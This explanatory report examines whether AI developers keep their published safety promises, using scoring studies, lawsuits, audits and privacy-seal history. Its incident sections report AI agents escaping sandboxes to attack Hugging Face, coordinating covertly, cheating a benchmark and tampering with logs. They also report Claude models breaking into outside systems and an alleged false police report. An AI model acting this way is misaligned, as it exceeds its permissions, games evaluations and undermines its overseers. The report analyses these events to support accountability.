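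3. Download the file again later and compare the hashes. If they match, the file hasn't changed.
4. If they differ, compare the texts. Look for missing numbers, shorter lists and verbs that have gone from "will" to "may".
5. Check whether the company's explanation mentions each change.

The fourth step is necessary because even a trivial edit changes the hash. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company documents, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in July 2026, although OpenAI had only removed the title from the opening line and added a loading indicator. In the same month, ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Many of the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the site found no apparent change to the safety findings.

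A hash also can't recover text that nobody saved. For older frameworks, readers can start with Zhu's collection, which includes the retrieved files, their sources and their hashes. Volunteer archives may not last. One collection at Open Terms Archive checked 141 documents from 48 generative AI services twice a day until it stopped on 1 December 2025.

Developers could spare outsiders most of this work by keeping old versions online. Anthropic already does this for the goals in its safety roadmap. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of a goal to at least match outside testers at finding ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, and readers can compare the result with the original promise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also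 has a section on changes to the scaling policy since the previous report. Reposting the three withdrawn versions of the compliance framework would let readers make the same comparison for the rules that California can enforce.

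## Do developers do what their pages say?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer keeps its published promises, because most studies grade developers' documents rather than their conduct. But several events in 2026 tested particular claims. In May, for example, OpenAI stated that it ran its models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with restricted access to outside networks. In July, agents it was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets.

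### Four studies that score developers

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

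Companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. With three indicators for each of the sixteen companies, that is about 8 points out of 48, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of them. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, and the commitment didn't require it to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also note that this commitment seems a poor fit for companies that largely don't develop models.

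SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, graded developers' written promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so most could do much better by copying their competitors.

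These scores rate what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. They help explain why practice is so hard to check, since most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for important actions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

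The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led by Stanford researchers published in December 2025, grades companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers added new indicators and companies, which may explain some of the drop. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures disclosure, so a developer that fully disclosed a poor safety record could still score well.

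The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to measuring conduct. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including safety benchmark scores, responses to major incidents, and which risk assessments companies carried out. Five companies also answered a survey. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior". It cited a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between leaders' reassuring messages and the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

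The grades cover more than conduct. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which may reflect their relations with campaigners more than how safely they work. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI led the index on risk assessment and had also come first in Wang and colleagues' study. Both results may have been fair on the evidence available, but neither study examined whether OpenAI's sandboxes were secure.

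### When a release tests a promise

xAI provides the simplest case, because it had committed itself to a number. In August 2025 it published the rule that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

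Google's case is less clear. A week after it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode in February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used the new model for a week while the published evaluation covered only its predecessor. Google may well have run the additional tests it mentioned, but users couldn't see them.

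OpenAI's dispute that month was over the meaning of a sentence in its Preparedness Framework. It had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, but according to Gallagher it also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the original wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

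### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's governance framework, which binds it under SB 53, describes risk tiers for different dangers. The project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had instead rated the models under its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework.

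The allegation is stronger for some dangers than for others. OpenAI's framework commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details of these assessments" when a model launches, which isn't a plain promise to publish a tier for every model. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the voluntary ratings give readers something similar to a published tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" for both, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI has no working tiers for harmful manipulation.

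The main gap is loss of control, for which the Midas Project notes the voluntary framework has no category. The voluntary framework does cover whether a model could speed up AI research, which the governance framework treats as one route to losing control. OpenAI reported that no GPT-5.6 model reached the "High" threshold for this. But readers can't learn from that rating whether a model could deceive its developers or avoid detection, which the loss-of-control tiers are meant to describe.

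SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so a court might have to decide whether ratings under another policy satisfy that requirement. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the suit is mainly about how the company contained and monitored its agents during tests.

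### What companies admit

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In a review in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. The review is good evidence that the delay happened, since the company had no reason to invent it, but weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, because Anthropic chose what to examine and publish.

Anyone with the records can find a late test by comparing two dates, but a judgment biased towards the convenient answer is much harder to find. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under its original rules. The opposite conclusion could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Gallagher, who quotes Karnofsky, adds that he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable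 decisions. He may be right, but an outsider would need the test records, and perhaps notes of the discussions, to judge.

### OpenAI's claims about containment

OpenAI published its governance framework on 28 May 2026. Three of its claims bear directly on what happened over the next seven weeks.

| What OpenAI claimed in May | What happened |
|---|---|
| Model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing network connections) | In late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet through a flaw in the sandbox |
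| Environments are "continuously monitored" | On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity |
| Staff triage, investigate and escalate potential safety incidents "as appropriate" | On-call staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, and decided not to stop the evaluation |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the late-May sighting, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June decision. Both draw on OpenAI's technical report. So some OpenAI staff knew about a hole in the sandbox at about the time the company published its claim, though the people who wrote the framework may not have known.

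The claims are mostly true if read literally. OpenAI did use sandboxes, and "by default" allows exceptions. The sandbox claim also appears under insider threats in a list of security measures, so OpenAI could say it was only describing how the company protects model weights from its staff. The monitoring worked well enough to raise an alert. But a customer would naturally have taken the framework to mean that models under test couldn't reach other people's computers. A reviewer who checked only that the sandboxes and monitoring tools existed would have passed OpenAI on both. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to read the alerts and ask what staff did about them.

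The attack took place during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests during the test. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 9 July, that same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Its system card described the safeguards as "our most robust yet", which may have been true of the public product. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But customers who read that description learned nothing about the same model running inside the company without some of those safeguards.

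Published rules tend to cover released models better than internal ones. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the attack.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on site for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators reported that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is much more useful to readers than an unexplained redaction.

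Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the main findings under the same title. Within four hours, the agents developed a universal cheat for the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

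However, the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. For the earlier warnings, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that make it look bad, including that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. But an outside investigation of whether OpenAI had kept its published promises would have needed to start in May.

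OpenAI's report also sets out a plan for better containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Outsiders can use the governance framework as one way to follow up on that plan. OpenAI's first yearly assessment of the framework is due by 1 January 2027, and the company must publish any material changes it makes. Readers will have good reason to question the sandbox sentence if it hasn't changed by next spring.

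### Anthropic's break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions had led them to believe they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

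It is unclear whether this contradicted anything on Anthropic's commitments page, which the company had updated a week before the first disclosure. Anthropic claimed on the page that it carried out "thorough testing" before release, and the break-ins resulted from its testing. None of the page's claims graded earlier in this reference describes how Anthropic isolates a model during a test. A promise to confirm before each run that the test environment has no internet connection would have been easy to check, and the misconfiguration would have violated it.

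OpenAI had made a more specific claim about containment, so critics could quote it against the company. A customer comparing the two pages in June might have preferred OpenAI's for its detail, and could not have known that either company's test environments were leaking.

### Behaviour specifications without matching tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish specifications of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. For instance, OpenAI's models should never generate sexual content involving minors, and Claude should avoid drastic or irreversible actions. System cards often don't report how well a model follows its specification.

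*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, uses the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex as an example. In the card, OpenAI discusses sandboxes and the avoidance of "data-destructive actions", but it doesn't clearly test whether the model stays within the scope its user agreed to, such as by pausing for approval when it should. The attack on Hugging Face involved later models and unusual test conditions, but it shows why somebody might want the results of such a test.

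A matching test may still miss the behaviour. Safeguards can weaken during extremely long conversations, which a short test wouldn't reveal, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. User reports can't reliably catch what tests miss, because people manipulated by a model may not realise it.

Some failures begin outside the model. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, led xAI's Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. xAI's framework from the following month describes no measures to prevent such changes. Chan therefore wants developers to explain their procedures as well as publish test results, for example by naming an employee responsible for ensuring that models follow the specification.

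Chan proposes that the system card report a test result for every behaviour in a specification or explain why there isn't one. Developers would publish further results after release and keep a record of significant violations. A card for a coding agent might list "pauses for approval before going beyond its task", followed by the share of test runs in which the agent did so and any serious incidents since the last release. Readers could also see from entries marked "no test yet" which promises had no evidence behind them.

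Readers would need to interpret the figures carefully. If an agent paused correctly in 95 per cent of tests and a competitor's did so in 98 per cent, the difference might only show that the second company wrote easier tests. A low score might also mean that the behaviour is hard to teach rather than that the developer made little effort. Chan warns that companies under pressure to report good results might make their specifications vaguer or leave out the hardest behaviours. Archived versions would not remove that risk, but readers could use them to notice when a behaviour disappeared from the list.

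The law only partly covers this gap. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give their specifications to the AI Office, but their duties to test and reduce risks apply only to behaviours connected with systemic risk. According to Chan, a model's failure to follow the law probably falls outside those duties.

### Safety statements in court

State attorneys general, a federal agency and several non-profits are challenging what AI companies have said about safety. As of early December 2026, none of the actions below had led to a finding that a company's safety statements were false.

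| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against whom | Subject | Type of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Concealing ChatGPT's risks | Lawsuit |
| August | Fifteen state attorneys general | OpenAI | Details of the Hugging Face attack | Letter |
| August | Alabama | OpenAI | The same attack | Subpoena |
| October | Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children | Lawsuit |
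| October | Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible consumer-protection violations | Investigation |
| November | Four non-profits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Lawsuit |
| November | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Lawsuit |

To show that a company deceived people, a plaintiff has to prove both what the company said and what was really happening. Public pages make it easy to prove what the company said. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving Floridians about its product. In the complaint, the Attorney General claims "personal knowledge" of the company's public statements but relies on "information and belief" for everything else, which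 means the state believes those allegations but has yet to prove them. A court can order a company to hand over internal emails and test records, which could show what was really happening.

The eight states that sued on 14 October make a similar claim, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI responds that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. These cases are mostly about how ChatGPT responded to users, so the courts may never examine what OpenAI says in its safety frameworks.

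The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may come closer to checking whether developers do what their pages say. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not show that a company broke the law.

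### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, deals most directly with the gap between safety statements and practice. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape and broke its own internal policies. The announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public".

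OpenAI's own account supports part of the state's allegations, including the alert in June and the decision to continue. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control", which could mean anything from a brief unauthorised connection to a full break-in.

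OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's break-ins lend some support to his first point. But even if other companies' sandboxes also leaked, OpenAI's description of its own would be no more accurate.

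The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The older laws probably appealed to the state partly because they avoid an argument over whether OpenAI's statements concerned "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could include SB 53.

The four non-profits sue under the same unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite incidents at more than one company, including a false report allegedly submitted to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model. They want a court order, not damages. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for campaign groups that were not themselves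 attacked by an AI agent.

California doesn't face that obstacle, and it may not need to prove deception. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, and a company can create one without saying anything false. The state could win an order for safer testing without the court deciding whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. A settlement would probably leave that question undecided too, since companies often settle without admitting fault.

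## How much should an outsider infer from an attestation?

An outsider should usually infer little from a developer's own statement that it follows its safety framework, because a developer that breaks its rules can easily post the same statement. A clean report from an independent auditor deserves more weight if the auditor would probably have failed a developer that broke its rules. In older schemes for website privacy and hiring software, statements and audits were often too weak to expose companies that broke the rules.

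### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose 100 AI developers follow their safety frameworks and 100 don't. Before reading any attestations, an outsider would give any one of them a 50 per cent chance of conforming. Suppose 95 per cent of the conforming developers would publish an attestation, and 80 per cent of the others would too, some dishonestly and some because their managers don't know about the lapses. Suppose also that an auditor who examined all 200 would pass 95 per cent of the conforming developers and 30 per cent of the others.

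| What the outsider finds | Conforming developers | Non-conforming developers | Chance that this developer conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attestation | 95 | 80 | 95 in 175, or 54 per cent |
| No attestation | 5 | 20 | 5 in 25, or 20 per cent |
| A clean audit report | 95 | 30 | 95 in 125, or 76 per cent |
| A failed audit | 5 | 70 | 5 in 75, or 7 per cent |

An attestation raises the estimated probability that a developer conforms by only four percentage points, because most developers publish one whether or not they conform. Few conforming developers fail to publish one, so its absence lowers the estimate by thirty points.

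Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same results in a form that works from any starting point:

- odds after the evidence = odds before it × (share of conforming developers that would produce the evidence ÷ share of non-conforming developers that would)

The ratio in brackets is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, for the attestation and 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2, for the clean audit. An outsider who starts at 20 per cent, perhaps because the developer has just had a serious incident, would reach only 23 per cent after an attestation and 44 per cent after a clean audit. Moving from even odds to 95 per cent would require a ratio of 19, which an auditor would provide by passing 95 per cent of conforming developers and only 5 per cent of the rest.

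A developer can also weaken an audit by choosing what to publish. Suppose it can hire up to three auditors in turn and publish the first clean report. If the auditors make mistakes independently, about 66 per cent of non-conforming developers would get a clean report, along with nearly all the conforming ones. A clean report would then raise the estimated chance that the developer conforms to 60 per cent instead of 76.

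Nobody knows how often AI developers break their rules, since few if any have published the results of a full conformance review. But an outsider can still ask how likely a developer that broke its rules would be to publish the same attestation page.

### Why a conforming developer may still be unsafe

Suppose the outsider also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer's framework is strict enough to contain the risks, and that this is independent of whether the developer follows it. After a clean conformance audit, the chance that the framework is strict enough and the developer follows it is half of 76 per cent, or 38 per cent. A more thorough conformance audit could never raise that figure above 50 per cent, because the auditor doesn't examine whether the framework is strict enough.

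A developer with a strict framework might fail an audit over a late report and still be safer than a competitor that meets every commitment in a lax one.

Frameworks also leave many decisions to the developer's judgment. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused one during a test of its abilities, the testers couldn't tell whether it was unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI took the cautious approach of assuming the model was capable and counted refusals as successes. A developer that counted them as failures would report a lower hazard score for the same model, and both could truthfully attest that they had tested for dangerous capabilities.

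OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on Astra's underlying alignment. A conformance reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved this decision, but not that the decision was good.

Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. Without setting a standard, the list would let outsiders compare developers' choices, which they can't do when each developer decides which ones to mention.

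### When silence gives a firm away

In theory, customers can learn a lot from voluntary statements if firms can prove them. Suppose five developers have safety practices that deserve scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers can't see the scores, but each developer can prove its own at no cost. Customers value every silent developer at the average score of the silent group.

1. If all five stay silent, customers value each at 60 points. The two best developers gain by publishing their scores.
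2. The remaining three average 40 points, so the developer with 60 publishes too.
3. The last two average 30 points, so the developer with 40 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 20 points is still silent, and customers value it correctly.

Economists call this process unravelling. It would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary, because even mediocre firms would rather publish than have customers mistake them for the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why sellers often stay silent anyway and whether certifiers report accurately.

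The process depends on developers proving their claims. If the developer with 20 points could claim 100 as easily as the best developer could, customers would learn nothing from anyone's claim. They learn about as little from a statement without evidence.

Proof also costs money. If an audit cost each developer the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 40 would net 25 by publishing, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent. The two worst developers would then both stay silent, and customers couldn't tell them apart.

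Customers must also know that a silent firm has something to report. It may be silent because it never ran the test or because the rule doesn't apply to it. Customers can also infer little from a missing attestation when few developers publish them. In the earlier example, if 10 per cent of conforming developers and 5 per cent of the others published attestations, a missing one would lower the estimate from 50 per cent to 49.

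### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City has something close to a compulsory annual attestation. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

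The main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes each, in October and November 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

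The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

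The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

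An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Unravelling fails here because publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than the fine, and because an employer that publishes nothing may have an innocent reason.

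### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching yielded 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because one audit can contain many ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

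The researchers found a 2024 renewal for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or posted a report that the researchers missed. Employers and auditors also tended to post the new report at the old one's web address, which left the earlier results unavailable to anyone who hadn't saved them.

Some audits were close to meaningless. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit like that is as likely to pass an unfair tool as a fair one, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and it gives a reader no evidence about whether the tool is fair.

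Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, auditors left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown. If the example with 100 men and 100 women also included 50 women whose sex was unknown to the auditor, and the tool rejected them all, the women's true selection rate would be 40 in 150, or 27 per cent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

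Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

### The regulator's own checks

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

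The comptroller's 17 findings were potential violations, and the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all 17 potential violations or to look for violations beyond those in complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

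The department found all 32 companies through published lists of employers that had posted audits. An employer therefore had a small chance of getting into trouble if it posted a flawed report and almost none if it posted nothing.

That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that has been led since early 2026 by a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now.

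State laws on frontier AI make this kind of silence harder. California, New York and Illinois define large developers by computing power and revenue, so a developer can't avoid being covered by describing its internal decisions differently. But outsiders still can't easily check how much computing power a developer has used.

### How a weak seal attracts the wrong firms

A seal of approval can be worse than uninformative. A well-known, honest firm gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but an untrustworthy firm can gain a lot from the certifier's reputation. If the certifier barely checks applicants, untrustworthy firms may be the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

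Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested the idea on two website privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see which sites sent junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared about half a million popular sites.

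| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum yearly fee | $7,999 | $7,000 |
| Main check on applicants | Their own assessments | Detailed evaluation, local membership and a satisfactory record on complaints |
| Certified sites in the comparison | 924 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy certified sites | 50 (5.4 per cent) | 3 (1.0 per cent) |
| Untrustworthy sites among the uncertified | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

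Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who initially gave a site a 50 per cent chance of being trustworthy should have lowered that to 31 per cent on seeing the seal.

Complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman also compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse. The seal also seems to have deteriorated. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The comparison over time is rougher because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

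TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings in a blog post, saying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may well have improved some sites. But the failure rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe was turning away the right applicants, and Edelman reported that TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe used different criteria. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, as long as its privacy policy disclosed what it did with their addresses. Some of the 50 bad sites may therefore have conformed to those rules. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Customers could similarly mistake an AI developer's attestation of conformance for evidence of safety.

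### What BBBOnLine did differently

BBBOnLine is a more encouraging case than TRUSTe. Both charged applicants similar fees, so firms paying for their own seals can't explain why BBBOnLine's results were better. The obvious difference is that BBBOnLine investigated applicants, while TRUSTe mostly accepted their answers. BBBOnLine also had local offices whose staff were close enough to judge whether a firm was honest.

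The evidence in its favour is still thin. With only three untrustworthy sites, the gap between BBBOnLine members and uncertified sites could be due to chance. When Edelman looked only at the more complex sites, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though that could also be chance. The safest conclusion is that careful vetting avoided the clear adverse selection found at TRUSTe.

BBBOnLine's vetting for its privacy seal was slow. It had issued only 631 of the seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. Its less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. AI auditors may find it easier to be thorough because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, but a registry that covers thousands of AI products would face the same problem as BBBOnLine.

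### The yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it checked every member each year. When the FTC (2015) approved its final order against the company, it said TRUSTe had allegedly skipped more than 1,000 of these yearly recertifications between 2006 and 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe replied that the skipped recertifications made up less than 10 per cent of the total. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe's chief executive regretted the lapses and called them isolated.

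If TRUSTe's figure is right, more than nine in ten of the promised checks took place. But visitors couldn't tell which sites lacked a recent check, because the seal looked the same either way. If the seal had shown the date of the last review, they could have.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped review. Consumer groups called this "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that the payment was a significant "portion" of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it didn't do, which suggests that TRUSTe may have kept some of the money.

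### Do attestations shield developers or expose them?

Critics fear that attestations become paperwork that protects companies from closer scrutiny. The history of TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, supports this fear. Its founding companies preferred private seals to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

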